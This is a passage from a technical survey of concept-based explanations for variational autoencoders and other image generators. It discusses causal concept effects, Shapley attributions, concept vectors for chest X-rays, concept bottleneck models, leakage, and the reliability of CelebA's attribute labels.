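They tested both versions on images in which they could change the concept themselves and so compute its true effect. Besides using the bars, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers and measured its effect on a classifier for these rooms. The percentages in the table show how often the concept (the colour red or the object) appeared in each of the two classes.

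| Images | Concept in each class | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | Comparison without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
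| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The decoder-only estimates were close to the truth, and the comparison without intervention was always too high. The version with the encoder was much less reliable. Its estimates captured only about half the effect when the concept and the class were almost perfectly correlated, and nearly none of it for one set of bars. The latent vector of a real image may still encode the image's colour, in which case reversing the colour label would change the picture too little. On coloured handwritten digits, both versions came within 0.005 of the true effects, which ranged from 0.058 to 0.094.

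These tests are probably easier than editing faces, because the pasted object always had the same size and position and the VAE only had to learn one simple change. For CelebA, the true effect was not available for comparison. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell men from women on photographs in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. For one woman, removing her glasses with the VAE lowered the output for "woman" from 0.88 to 0.40. With a classifier trained on a 60–40 split, removing another person's glasses lowered it only from 0.94 to 0.92. These results fit the expectation that the more biased classifier relies on glasses, but the VAE may also have changed other parts of the face in both cases.

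Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks for when the true effect is unknown. One treats the class itself as the concept, which should have a large effect. The measured effect was 0.152. With ten digits, the maximum is 0.2, because a complete change of prediction lowers one probability by 1, raises another by 1 and leaves eight unchanged, for an average change of 2 ÷ 10. The other check uses a meaningless label assigned at random, and its measured effect was 0.003. Failing either check would cast doubt on the estimates, but passing both doesn't prove that they are right.

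The random label also helps test concept vectors. One can compute a vector from randomly labelled faces, scale it to the length of the glasses vector, and add it to the same faces. If the output for "glasses" also rises, part of the measured effect is unrelated to glasses.

The causal concept effect and the effect of a concept vector are calculated in nearly the same way, but they rest on opposite assumptions. Goyal and colleagues assume that the VAE's images are good enough and use them to study the classifier, whereas to study the VAE we have to assume that the classifier is good enough. We can't tell from a rise of 0.60 alone which of the two networks produced it.

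### Dividing an effect among latent variables

A concept vector changes many latent variables at once. De Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020) measure how much each variable contributes using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members (*Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*). A latent variable's Shapley value is the amount it contributes to the output when added to those already included, averaged over all the orders in which the variables can be added.

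Suppose there are two latent variables, A and B, and the output is a classifier's score for glasses. The score is 0 with neither variable, 0.5 with A alone, 0.1 with B alone, and 0.8 with both.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The shares are 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, which add up to the full 0.8. Alone, A contributes 0.5 and B contributes 0.1, and the remaining 0.2 appears only when they occur together. The Shapley method gives half of this 0.2 to each. This divides the score fairly, but the shares don't show that B contributes little without A.

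A latent variable always has some value, so "without A" needs a definition. De Mijolla and colleagues replace the missing variables with their values from another image, decode the mixture, and average the output over many such images. If S is the set of variables that keep their original values, the score is

v(S) = average over x′ of f(D(z_S(x), z_rest(x′)))

where x is the image to explain and x′ is another image from the dataset. Ten latent variables have 1,024 possible sets S, and 400 have about 10¹²⁰, so in practice one estimates the shares from a random sample. De Mijolla and colleagues typically used 10,000 samples for each value.

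They tested the method on dSprites with a simple rule whose correct explanation they knew. The rule sorted images by the number of white pixels in the upper half, which depends mainly on the shape's size and vertical position. The Shapley values for a β-TCVAE's latent variables correctly attributed most of the result to these two factors. But they had first rotated the latent space so that its axes lined up with horizontal and vertical position. With faces, nobody knows the right rotation, so the Shapley values may be correct for variables that have no useful names.

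They saw a mild form of this problem with handwritten digits. Their VAE mixed stroke thickness with the size of the enclosed hole, which they say can slightly corrupt explanations of a program that detects holes. Combining values from different images can also create combinations that never occur in the data, such as one person's beard on another person's otherwise feminine face. The decoder may draw these badly, in which case the shares partly reflect its errors.

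De Mijolla and colleagues also explain classifiers or fixed rules. For a classifier of attractiveness trained on CelebA, gender had the largest influence, and age, eyeglasses and blond hair also mattered. They edited these attributes with a GAN, so the result isn't evidence about glasses in a VAE. To study a VAE, one would let f be a reliable glasses classifier and divide its score for a decoded face among the latent variables.

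### Concept vectors for chest X-rays

*Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* tested where concept edits change chest X-rays. It used an ordinary autoencoder, which has no prior over its latent variables and was trained only to reconstruct the X-rays. Each concept vector was the normal of a linear classifier, computed from 250 X-rays with a condition and 250 without. The researchers added this vector to an X-ray's latent representation and subtracted it, decoded both results, and mapped where the pixels changed most.

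The researchers first checked whether different samples gave the same vector. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, vectors from different samples of the same hospital dataset, NIH, had an average similarity of 0.27, or an angle of about 75 degrees. Between NIH and CheXpert, a dataset from another source, the similarity was only 0.10. The researchers call even this very high for such a large latent space, where random vectors had similarities around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Still, a user who relied on a single sample would get a rather arbitrary direction.

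Averaging several vectors helped a lot. The similarity between averages was 0.97 within NIH and 0.41 between the two datasets. But averaging removes only random differences, not a consistent correlation such as one between atelectasis and chest tubes.

To test the maps, the researchers compared them with boxes that experts had drawn around each condition. The measure was intersection over union (IoU), the area that the map and the box share divided by the area that they cover together. The baseline was Latent Shift, a method from Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, which also edits an autoencoder's latent vector but gets the direction from a disease classifier:

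z′ = z + λ ∂f(D(z))/∂z

Here f is the classifier's output for the disease and λ is the step size. The gradient is different for every X-ray, whereas a concept vector is the same for all of them.

| Condition | IoU with the averaged NIH vector | IoU with Latent Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.363 | 0.286 |
| Effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.050 | 0.143 |
| Mass | 0.064 | 0.141 |
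| Atelectasis | 0.039 | 0.096 |
| Nodule | 0.0004 | 0.009 |

The concept vector did better only for cardiomegaly. When the map and the box have equal areas, as in Cohen and colleagues' procedure, an IoU of 0.363 means that they share about half their area. For atelectasis, they share about 8%. Adding the vector often made no meaningful difference for conditions that affect small areas. The researchers suspect this is because the autoencoder reconstructs small details too poorly and because small lesions appear in different places, while the heart stays in roughly the same place. The varying location is a basic problem for a single vector, which can't easily enlarge a nodule in the upper left lung of one patient and the lower right lung of another.

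The choice of vector may have contributed too, since Pahde and colleagues' results support using a difference of means to add a concept. The success with cardiomegaly is also less impressive than it looks, because the heart is large and always near the middle, so even a map that was the same for every patient might overlap the box fairly well. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, a plain gradient map of one classifier reached 0.35 for cardiomegaly without any editing.

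Overlap with a box is not a reliable measure of a good explanation either. When Cohen and colleagues gave their autoencoder a larger latent space, the IoU rose, but the edited images changed less smoothly and in ways that seemed unrelated to the disease. They also asked two radiologists to rate their confidence in 240 of a classifier's positive predictions, half of them wrong, using ordinary saliency maps and Latent Shift. On a five-point scale, Latent Shift raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 on average. Their confidence in wrong predictions didn't fall and may have risen slightly, by 0.04. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same experiment, describes a case where the edits were more useful. The classifier had mistaken an implanted port for a mass, and the edit made this obvious by shrinking the port.

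### What a successful edit does not prove

If adding the glasses vector puts glasses on most faces, the decoder responds to that direction, at least for steps of the size used. The edit is weaker evidence that the VAE uses the same direction to represent glasses in real photographs.

One reason is that a large step can leave the region where the decoder was trained. Under a standard Gaussian prior, positions along any direction have a standard deviation of 1. If an average face is moved six units along a vector of length 1, only about one random draw in a billion would lie as far or farther in that direction. Cohen and colleagues found that overly large steps distorted the X-rays, which then no longer represented the disease. They limited the step so that the classifier's prediction fell by 30% in one direction and rose by 5% in the other, and noted that the suitable range differs greatly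 between decoders. Measuring the effect at several step sizes would show whether glasses appear gradually within the normal range or only in distorted faces beyond it.

Different directions can also produce the same edit. If the decoder ignores latent variable 212, adding any amount of that variable to the glasses vector changes neither the picture nor the measured effect. Directions that produce different pictures can also get the same score, since one may add thin frames and another dark sunglasses, and both raise the output for "glasses".

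Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021) constructed a case like this with 3D Shapes in *DISSECT*. Their classifier accepted an image if the object was red or the floor was cyan, so changing either color could turn a rejected image into an accepted one. An earlier method found only one of these changes, and a version that could produce two edits found the same one twice. DISSECT found both because it trains its generator to make the edits distinguishable. The earlier method's edits alone would have given a working but incomplete explanation.

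One can test a particular direction by encoding the edited face again. If its latent vector differs from the original face's by roughly αv, the encoder and decoder are consistent along that direction. If it differs in some other way, the decoder produces glasses in response to a change that the encoder would not produce for a person wearing them. Consistency would still not show that the direction represents only glasses.

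Finally, the attribute classifier may be wrong. Monteiro and colleagues' digit classifier was 99.2% accurate when trained on digits with random colours, but only 90.7% accurate when trained on digits whose colour usually indicated which digit they were. Similarly, a glasses classifier trained on CelebA could respond to masculine features, and part of the 0.60 rise in "glasses" would then be the rise in "male" counted again. Melistas and colleagues got very low scores for baldness after several kinds of edit, which they attribute to the small number of bald people in the training data. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the generators failed to generate bald heads or the classifier failed to recognise them.

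## Can the names be built into the model?

One can reserve part of a VAE's latent space for eyeglasses before training, rather than search for them in the finished model. The simplest design is the conditional VAE, which Goyal and colleagues used to remove glasses from faces by switching a label in the decoder's input from 1 (glasses) to 0 (no glasses).

However, switching the label may change the image too little if the ordinary latent variables also encode the glasses. *Adversarial Information Factorization* trains the encoder to keep this information out of those variables, but then the decoder's only information about the glasses is a single number, the label. Sunglasses and rimless reading glasses both have the label 1, so the label doesn't specify which to draw.

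### A subspace for each label

To leave room for such differences, Klys, Snell and Zemel (2018), in *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders*, gave each label two latent variables. Their conditional subspace VAE (CSVAE) divides the latent space into w, which belongs to the labels, and z, which holds everything else. A model with labels for glasses and facial hair has four variables in w, two for each label. Training minimises, with a weight on each term,

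reconstruction error + KL(q(w | x, y) ‖ p(w | y)) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) + I(y; z)

where x is the image and y its labels. The second term compares w with a prior that depends on the label. For one value of the label, both variables have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and for the other, mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The paper's formula and its explanation disagree about which of these stands for "present". But its editing procedure sets the variables of all other attributes to zero, so zero presumably means "absent". Bare faces then lie close to a single point, while faces with glasses spread over a region ten times as wide in each direction, and a face's position in that region can record what its glasses look like.

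The last term, I(y; z), is the mutual information between the labels and z. Because computing it exactly is intractable, another network learns to predict the label from z, while the encoder learns to make those predictions as uncertain as possible. A prediction of 0.9 for glasses has an entropy of 0.47 bits and a prediction of 0.5 has 1 bit, the maximum, so the encoder does better when glasses can't be predicted from z.

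To edit a face, one keeps its z and chooses a new point in w. In the published examples, different points produced glasses with different rims and several styles of sunglasses.

Klys and colleagues trained their models on all the CelebA photographs with glasses and twice as many without. They then switched the attribute in each test photograph and used a classifier to check the result:

| Model | Adding glasses | Removing glasses | Overall |
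|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE, difference of means | 5.0% | 65.0% | 25.0% |
| Conditional VAE | 100.0% | 88.1% | 96.0% |
| Conditional VAE, label information removed from z | 100.0% | 85.5% | 95.2% |
| CSVAE | 99.4% | 100.0% | 99.6% |

The CSVAE's lead over the conditional VAEs comes entirely from removing glasses. The ordinary VAE did very badly at adding them, but it was tested with a single step the length of the concept vector, and a longer step might have worked more often. Klys and colleagues point out that extreme latent values can keep raising the classifier's accuracy long after the pictures have become poor.

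The classifier also doesn't measure whether the rest of the face stayed the same. A second test does this better, using the Toronto Faces Dataset, which has photographs of the same person with different expressions. Klys and colleagues changed the expression in a photograph and compared the result with a real photograph of the same person with that expression. The mean squared error was 71.1 for the CSVAE, 74.3 for both conditional VAEs, 75.9 for the ordinary VAE and 91.2 for the unedited photograph. The CSVAE was still the best, but by much less than the classifier results suggest.

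Keeping label information out of z can also push out information about correlated attributes. Suppose 70% of the people with glasses in the training photographs are men, but only 40% of the people without. If z recorded a person's sex, it would help to predict whether that person wore glasses. The penalty therefore pushes information about sex out of z, and the only other place for it is w. The variables reserved for glasses could then also change how masculine a face looks. Balancing the photographs so that the proportion of men is the same with and without glasses would remove this pressure.

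### What a label leaves out

*Capturing Label Characteristics in VAEs* (Joy, Schmon and colleagues, 2020) also argues that a latent variable should hold more than the label. The label "young" doesn't describe the features that make a particular face look young, so a decoder given only the label must get those features from the rest of the latent space.

The characteristic capturing VAE (CCVAE) gives each of 18 CelebA labels its own continuous latent variable. Values of 2 and 4 might both count as glasses, for example, but the decoder can draw different glasses for each. A small classifier predicts each label from that label's variable alone, which encourages the encoder to put the relevant information there. Unlike the CSVAE, the CCVAE has no network that penalises label information in the remaining variables. It can also learn from unlabelled photographs by treating a missing label as another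 unknown. It classified the labels with 90.0% accuracy when every training photograph was labelled, and 83.2% when only 0.4% were.

To test the separation, Joy and colleagues combined the named variables of one photograph with the remaining variables of another and decoded the mixture. If the separation were complete, a classifier would assign the labelled attributes the same probabilities as it did for the first photograph. With all labels available, the log-probabilities differed by 0.76 on average, compared with 1.14 for an earlier model that puts the labels directly into the latent space. The separation was better than in the earlier model but still far from complete, since a difference of 0.76 corresponds to a factor of about 2.1 in the probability if the logarithms are natural.

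The variable for neckties also controlled whether the person wore a shirt or had a bare neck. This is a natural result of the training, because a shirt collar helps to predict a necktie. The name "necktie" accurately describes what the classifier uses the variable to predict, but it is too narrow to cover everything the variable changes in the decoder's images.

### A concept bottleneck inside the generator

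Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, insert a layer of named concepts into a generative model. The model then has three parts: the network before the bottleneck, the bottleneck itself, and the network after it. In a VAE, the bottleneck is the first layer of the decoder, so it receives the latent vector from the encoder and passes its output to the rest of the decoder. It works as follows:

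1. From the latent vector, compute two vectors for each concept, w⁺ for "present" and w⁻ for "absent".
2. From these two vectors, estimate the probability ĉ that the concept is present.
3. Pass on the mixture w = ĉw⁺ + (1 − ĉ)w⁻.
4. Pass on one more vector for everything that has no name.

For example, if w⁺ = (1, 0), w⁻ = (0, 1) and ĉ = 0.1 for glasses, the mixture is (0.1, 0.9). To add glasses, a user sets ĉ to 1, which changes the mixture to (1, 0).

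The unnamed vector is necessary because no list of concepts describes a whole face. In a GAN with this layer, removing the unnamed vector made the images much worse. But it also gives the model another place to store information about glasses. The training loss therefore has three terms:

L = L_task + αL_con + βL_orth

L_task is the usual loss of the generative model, which for a VAE is the negative of its objective. The concept loss L_con is the cross-entropy between each ĉ and the true label, and it is small when the bottleneck predicts the labels well. The orthogonality loss L_orth is the average absolute cosine similarity between the concept vectors and the unnamed vector, so minimizing it pushes them towards right angles. The numbers α and β weight the last two terms.

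Neither added term guarantees that changing a named concept will change that feature in the output. Let g be 1 for a face with glasses and −1 for a face without. If the concept vector is (g, 0) and the unnamed vector is (0, g), they are always at right angles, yet both encode whether the face has glasses. A decoder could use the unnamed vector to produce the glasses and ignore the concept. The concept loss can also be low when changing the concept has no effect. If w⁺ and w⁻ are identical and both contain the label, the bottleneck can predict ĉ perfectly, but changing ĉ doesn't change the mixture.

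These failures are hypothetical, but the results for VAEs show that the controls often had no visible effect. Ismail and colleagues measured steerability, the share of attempts in which setting a concept changes the output as intended. For each concept, they collected 1,000 random latent vectors that produced images in which a classifier did not detect the concept. They then switched the concept on and counted the new images in which the classifier detected it.

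| Dataset | Conditional VAE | Concept bottleneck VAE |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 8 concepts | 5.9% | 16.3% |
| CelebA, 40 concepts | 5.3% | 15.5% |
| Birds, 10 concepts | 1.2% | 10.7% |

The bottleneck roughly tripled the success rate on faces, but about five out of six attempts still failed. The success rate for smiling was 19.4%. The bottleneck did not make the images worse. Ismail and colleagues compared them using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones. The FID was 8.2 with the bottleneck and 8.4 without it, where lower is better.

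The same paper reports a much more favourable result from a small manual check. The researchers set "male" and "smiling" in 50 samples from the bottleneck VAE and judged that 87% of the images matched the settings. This is hard to reconcile with the automatic test's success rates of 14.3% and 19.4% for these two concepts, unless many of the samples already had the requested attributes. The automatic test excludes such samples, so it is better evidence of whether the controls change the image.

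Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare. Klys and colleagues' conditional VAE added glasses to every face, whereas Ismail and colleagues' conditional VAE succeeded in 5.9% of attempts on average. The first model had one label and edited photographs of real people. The second started from random latent vectors and had eight labels, which probably did not include glasses. A weak baseline could also make the bottleneck look more effective than it is.

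### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a variable with a concept's name carries other information as well. Suppose a model assigns the following values to its eyeglasses variable:

| Person | Value of the eyeglasses variable |
|---|---|
| Young, no glasses | 0.1 |
| Old, no glasses | 0.2 |
| Young, glasses | 0.8 |
| Old, glasses | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the variable identifies glasses perfectly. But its exact value can also encode the person's age, so a decoder may produce wrinkles at 0.9 and smooth skin at 0.8. Setting the variable to 0.9 would then add glasses to a young person's face and make it look older.

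Leakage can occur even if the model has only learned about the named concepts. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, repeated an earlier experiment on handwritten digits that showed this. They trained a concept bottleneck classifier with two concepts, "4" and "5", using only images of those two digits. Then they gave it the other eight digits and tried to tell from its two concept values whether each digit was even or odd. Their measure of leakage is

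2 × |accuracy − ½|

which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. The bottleneck's leakage was about 28%, corresponding to an accuracy of 64%. The variables named "4" and "5" therefore contained information about digits that were neither.

More labels for 4s and 5s would not prevent this leakage. Marconato and colleagues attribute it to a shift between the training data and the test data. The values for 4 and 5 respond to strokes and curves that other digits also have, and nothing in the training stops them from responding to those digits too. On dSprites, the researchers trained models on shapes that stayed in almost the same place and tested them on shapes in other places. Leakage about position was 80% for the concept bottleneck, although position is independent of the named factors.

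GlanceNets combine a VAE with a classifier. One group of latent variables represents named concepts, and the classifier uses only this group. Another group has no names and only helps to reconstruct the image. Some of the training images have concept labels, and training penalizes the model when its named variables disagree with those labels.

Marconato and colleagues also define what these variables should achieve, which they call alignment. It has two conditions:

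- **Disentanglement:** fixing a factor, such as size, also fixes its latent variable, whatever the other factors are.
- **Monotonicity:** as the factor increases, the latent variable always moves in the same direction.

The second condition excludes variables that depend on only one factor but in a misleading way. If an object's size s runs from 1 to 5, the variable z = (s − 3)² takes the values 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. It depends only on size, but the smallest and largest objects have the same value, so a user who increased z would not know whether the object would grow or shrink. The variable z = 2s + 1 satisfies both conditions. The second condition adds little for a yes/no concept such as glasses.

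GlanceNets had better alignment than concept bottleneck classifiers in 13 of 15 comparisons on dSprites, CelebA and MPI3D, a set of robotic-arm images. With all labels, the advantage on CelebA was almost 8 percentage points, but that comparison covered only ten attributes, chosen because the concept bottleneck could fit them well. When only 1% of the CelebA photographs had concept labels, both kinds of model did poorly.

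To deal with leakage, GlanceNets reject an image as unfamiliar if the decoder reconstructs it badly or if its latent vector is far from the typical vectors of all the training classes. In the experiment with digits, this reduced leakage to about 2% but did not make the named variables cleaner. Without rejection, the same kind of model leaked about 30%, slightly more than the concept bottleneck. With rejection, the model turned away about 85% of the test digits, and Marconato and colleagues replaced its answer for each of these with a random one. Even if the other 15% still leaked at the old rate, overall leakage would be only 0.15 × 30%, or 4.5%.

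Rejection helps when a model might be confident about something it has never encountered. It doesn't help with the eyeglasses variable that also encodes age, because all four people in that example could be typical of the training photographs. A later paper by the same researchers, *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), adds that a concept has to match the user's vocabulary, and that how to collect the necessary annotations from the user is still an open problem.

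### Variables wired to gene programmes

Biologists can give latent variables names without labelling any samples, because databases already list which genes belong to which gene programmes. These are sets of genes that act together, for example when a cell responds to a virus. VEGA and expiMap are VAEs for measurements of gene activity in single cells, and they use such lists to decide which connections the decoder may have. Before any rescaling of the output, the decoder's value for a gene is

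x = m₁w₁z₁ + m₂w₂z₂ + … + mₙwₙzₙ

Here z₁ to zₙ are the latent variables, one per programme, and w₁ to wₙ are weights that the model learns. Each m is 1 if the gene belongs to that programme and 0 if it does not. A variable named "response to viruses" therefore has no connection to a gene outside that programme. (expiMap can relax this rule and add genes to a programme, at a penalty.)

A strict mask limits the effect of a gene-programme variable for every cell, which is a stronger guarantee than any of the face models provide. In those models, an eyeglasses variable can affect every pixel, and only tests can show whether it does.

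But the name does not guarantee that the variable measures how active the programme is. The encoder has no mask, so the value it assigns may depend on any gene. Programmes also overlap. If two of them share eight of their ten genes and those eight become more active, the model can raise either variable and reconstruct the data almost equally well. A biologist might then conclude that one programme was active when the cell was using the other. Comparing several training runs, or checking the genes that the programmes don't share, would help detect this.

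### Adding names to a finished generator

Anyone free to choose a model can avoid many problems of after-the-fact explanation by using one with names built in. But studying such a model shows only what its training made it encode, and doesn't explain a model trained without names. For example, finding a glasses subspace in a CSVAE is not evidence that an ordinary VAE has one.

In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) avoid this by leaving a finished generator unchanged and training a small added network to connect the generator's internal values to names. They tested the method on GANs and diffusion models but not on VAEs, although one could insert the same kind of network into a VAE's decoder.

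Their concept bottleneck autoencoder sits in the middle of the generator. The first half of the generator produces an internal vector h. The autoencoder's encoder turns h into a list of concept scores, and its decoder turns the list into a new vector h′, from which the second half of the generator makes the image. Each yes/no concept has two scores, such as 3 for "smiling" and −1 for "not smiling". The list also includes 40 numbers without names. The training has three goals:

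1. The new vector and its image should match the original ones.
2. The concept scores should agree with the labels that a separate classifier gives the generated image.
3. When two scores of a concept are swapped, the classifier should detect the change in the new image, and encoding the new vector should recover the changed concept.

The third goal addresses a weakness in Ismail and colleagues' loss, which does not directly reward the model when changing a concept affects the image.

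The concept controller is simpler because it keeps only the encoder, which is trained only to predict the concepts from h. To make a face smile, one searches for a small change to h, of at most 0.1 in each component, that makes the controller predict a smile. The second half of the generator then turns the changed vector into an image.

Kulkarni and colleagues summarise their main results in a single comparison, but the figures come from different generators and datasets:

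| Measure | Generator and dataset | Ismail and colleagues | Bottleneck autoencoder | Concept controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability | GAN, CelebA | 25.60% | 47.34% | 51.14% |
| Concept accuracy | GAN, CelebA | Not reported | 86.56% | 87.65% |
| FID (lower is better) | StyleGAN2, CelebA-HQ | 9.1 (on CelebA) | 9.52 | 7.65 |
| Training time in GPU hours | StyleGAN2, CelebA-HQ | 50 | 14 | 6 |

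StyleGAN2 is a larger GAN that generates more detailed images. Concept accuracy is how often the concept scores agree with a classifier applied to the finished image.

The improvement in steerability is large, but the comparison is not exact. Kulkarni and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier results with the released code, so they took the 25.60% from the original paper, which used a different classifier to judge the images. For image quality, comparing each method with its own unmodified generator is more informative. The bottleneck autoencoder raised the FID from 7.66 to 9.52, while the controller left it almost unchanged at 7.65. Ismail and colleagues' layer raised it only from 9.0 to 9.1. The 50 hours cover training an ordinary StyleGAN2, whereas the 14 and 6 hours exclude training the generator.

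The new methods need no labelled photographs of their own, but in these tests they took the names from a classifier trained on labelled data. For StyleGAN2, replacing that classifier with CLIP, a general model that matches images to text, lowered the autoencoder's concept accuracy from 86.04% to 67.26% and its steerability from 40.27% to 20.61%.

The names also cover only the concepts on the list. The eight concepts for CelebA-HQ included smiling and lipstick but not eyeglasses. The researchers looked at the images that most strongly activated each of the 40 unnamed numbers and found that one responded to sunglasses and another to earrings, both of which a user who inspected only the named scores would have missed.

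These methods differ in how well they explain the original generator. With the bottleneck autoencoder, the generator produces the image from h′ instead of h, and the autoencoder has learned to change h′ in whatever way produces a smile. Its concept scores therefore describe a modified generator. The concept controller comes closer to explaining the original because it adds nothing to the path from h to the image. If a small change to h produces a smile, the original generator can produce that smile from a nearby internal vector. But as with any successful edit, this does not show that the generator uses the same change when it produces smiling faces on its own.

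## What can serve as ground truth for a concept explanation?

Even perfect labels are not ground truth for a concept explanation, because they record what is in an image, not how a model represents or uses that content. Suppose two VAEs train on the same photographs, in which most people with eyeglasses are men. One VAE encodes the glasses in its latent variables. The other does not, but it still gives most wearers higher "eyeglasses" scores because it encodes masculine features. A photograph of a man with glasses has the same label for both models, but a correct explanation of one model would be wrong for the other.

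Checking an explanation directly would require knowing what the model's weights compute in terms people understand, which is what the explanation is supposed to provide. Researchers instead compare explanations with things they already know, such as labels, the settings of a rendering program or experts' outlines of an object. Each comparison can reveal some mistakes but not others.

### How good are CelebA's labels?

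Human labels provide a test of whether a concept score separates photographs with glasses from those without. In the example, both VAEs might pass this test. The labels also determine the concept vector, so labeling errors can affect both the explanation and its test.

CelebA's creators report only that a professional company assigned the labels. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) reports that two annotators who independently labelled 1,000 random photographs from the dataset disagreed about glasses in only three, all of which showed glasses pushed up onto the head. The paper also identifies 5,068 pairs of CelebA images that show the same picture of a face, perhaps with different brightness. The original glasses labels conflicted in ten of these pairs, whereas assigning the same number of labels at random would have produced about 450 conflicts.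 Two people also agreed on the correct labels for a larger sample. By their judgment, 3% of the 500 "glasses" labels and 0.43% of the 925 "no glasses" labels were wrong.

*MAAD-Face* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) reports a smaller check in which three people looked at 50 photographs with each label. They rejected four of the "glasses" labels and none of the others.

Labeling errors at this rate do little harm to a concept vector. Suppose 3% of the "glasses" group are really bare faces, 0.43% of the other group really wear glasses, and these errors are unrelated to anything else in the photographs. The difference between the two groups' averages is then 0.97 − 0.0043, or about 0.966, times the true difference, so the vector is slightly shorter but keeps its direction. For glasses, correlations with other attributes are probably a bigger problem than wrong labels.

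Other attributes have much worse labels. Wu and colleagues estimate that 43% of the "bald" labels are wrong, which may be another reason for the very low baldness scores that Melistas and colleagues attributed to the small number of bald people. About 21% of the faces without the label "mouth slightly open" have an open mouth, compared with an error rate of 1.6% for faces with the label. (Wu and colleagues' abstract swaps these two rates.) White used this attribute to separate smiling from having an open mouth, so some of White's "closed" mouths were probably open. If most of the mislabelled mouths are only slightly open, the resulting vector would represent a wide-open mouth better than a slightly open one.

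### Errors and disagreements

Calling a label wrong assumes that there is a right answer. A more detailed definition would settle whether glasses pushed up onto the head count, but a definition of "attractive" would only replace one person's taste with another's. The table compares several attributes, and its last column shows how often Terhörst and colleagues' evaluators agreed with CelebA on 100 photographs, half of them with the attribute.

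| Attribute | Annotators disagreed, out of 1,000 photographs | Conflicting duplicates, out of 5,068 pairs | Conflicts relative to random labels | Evaluators agreed with CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 2% | 96% |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | 8% | 94% |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | 19% | 81% |
| Oval face | 466 | 535 | 29% | 62% |
| High cheekbones | 512 | 343 | 14% | 88% |

Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed on "oval face" and "high cheekbones" no more often than if they had guessed at random. A concept vector for "oval face" may still describe something real about the VAE, but a user may picture a different kind of face from the one the labellers had in mind.

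The original labels for "High cheekbones" are fairly consistent across duplicates, even though the two new annotators could not agree. CelebA's labellers may have followed a rule that these annotators did not share. For example, they may have often given the label to smiling people, whose cheeks are raised. This would fit the finding in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* that the vectors for "High cheekbones" and "Smiling" point in very similar directions. Consistent labels can therefore define a concept precisely without matching what other people mean by it.

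Disagreement between annotators also limits what a test score can mean. White's smile detector matched CelebA's labels on 87% of photographs, while the two annotators matched each other on 86%. Some of the detector's apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous faces.

### Rendered factors, planted features and boxes

Rendered images avoid these problems because their factors are known. Researchers can also change one factor at a time, render the image again and see which latent variables respond, which shows, for example, whether a variable depends on size alone. But knowing the factors doesn't establish whether the model has encoded all of them, and the rendering program's settings are not necessarily concepts that people use. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* illustrates this difference with a ripe apple. Biological processes cause its appearance, but most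 people know little about them and just call the apple red.

A planted feature such as Brocki and Chung's squares can rule out proxies. If researchers choose at random which photographs get a square, nothing else in a photograph predicts it. A score that detects the square in new photographs must therefore depend on the square itself, and a saliency map that leaves it out is wrong. Labels for glasses provide a weaker test because masculine features may predict them. However, a solid square is much simpler than a pair of glasses, and the VAE has to train on the altered photographs, so the test applies to a different model from the one the user wanted to explain.

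Bounding boxes and masks mark where an object is, but not which pixels the encoder uses. For the VAE that has lost the glasses, a correct saliency map might highlight a beard. It would have zero overlap with a box around the glasses, so the test would count it as a failure. Similarly, the low overlaps on chest X-rays could be due to a fault in the map or in the model.

Wu and colleagues instead use location to judge the model. They trained a network to detect open mouths, once with the original labels and once with corrected ones. On average, the heat maps focused on the mouth only for the network trained on corrected labels, and the researchers take this as evidence that it learned the concept better. That conclusion assumes the heat maps are right. Testing the heat maps would require assuming that the network uses the mouth, so the same overlap between heat map and mouth can't support both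 conclusions.

### When the test shares the explanation's mistake

An attribute classifier can check thousands of edited faces, but it may have learned the same mistake as the explanation. Suppose a classifier trains on photographs in which most people with glasses are men, and learns to compute

output for "glasses" = 0.1 + 0.6 × glasses + 0.3 × masculine features

where each feature is 0 or 1. The table shows its output for different edits to a photograph of a woman without glasses. The numbers are invented.

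| Change to the picture | Output for "glasses" | Does the picture show glasses? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | No |
| Masculine features | 0.4 | No |
| Glasses | 0.7 | Yes |
| Glasses and masculine features | 1.0 | Yes |

A concept vector computed from the same photographs would contain the same mixture and so produce the last edit. Because of this mixture, the classifier would give it a higher score than a vector that adds only glasses. Even a vector that made the woman look like a man without adding glasses would raise the classifier's output by 0.3. Checking the classifier on new photographs from the same dataset would not reveal the problem if most people wearing glasses in those photographs are also men.

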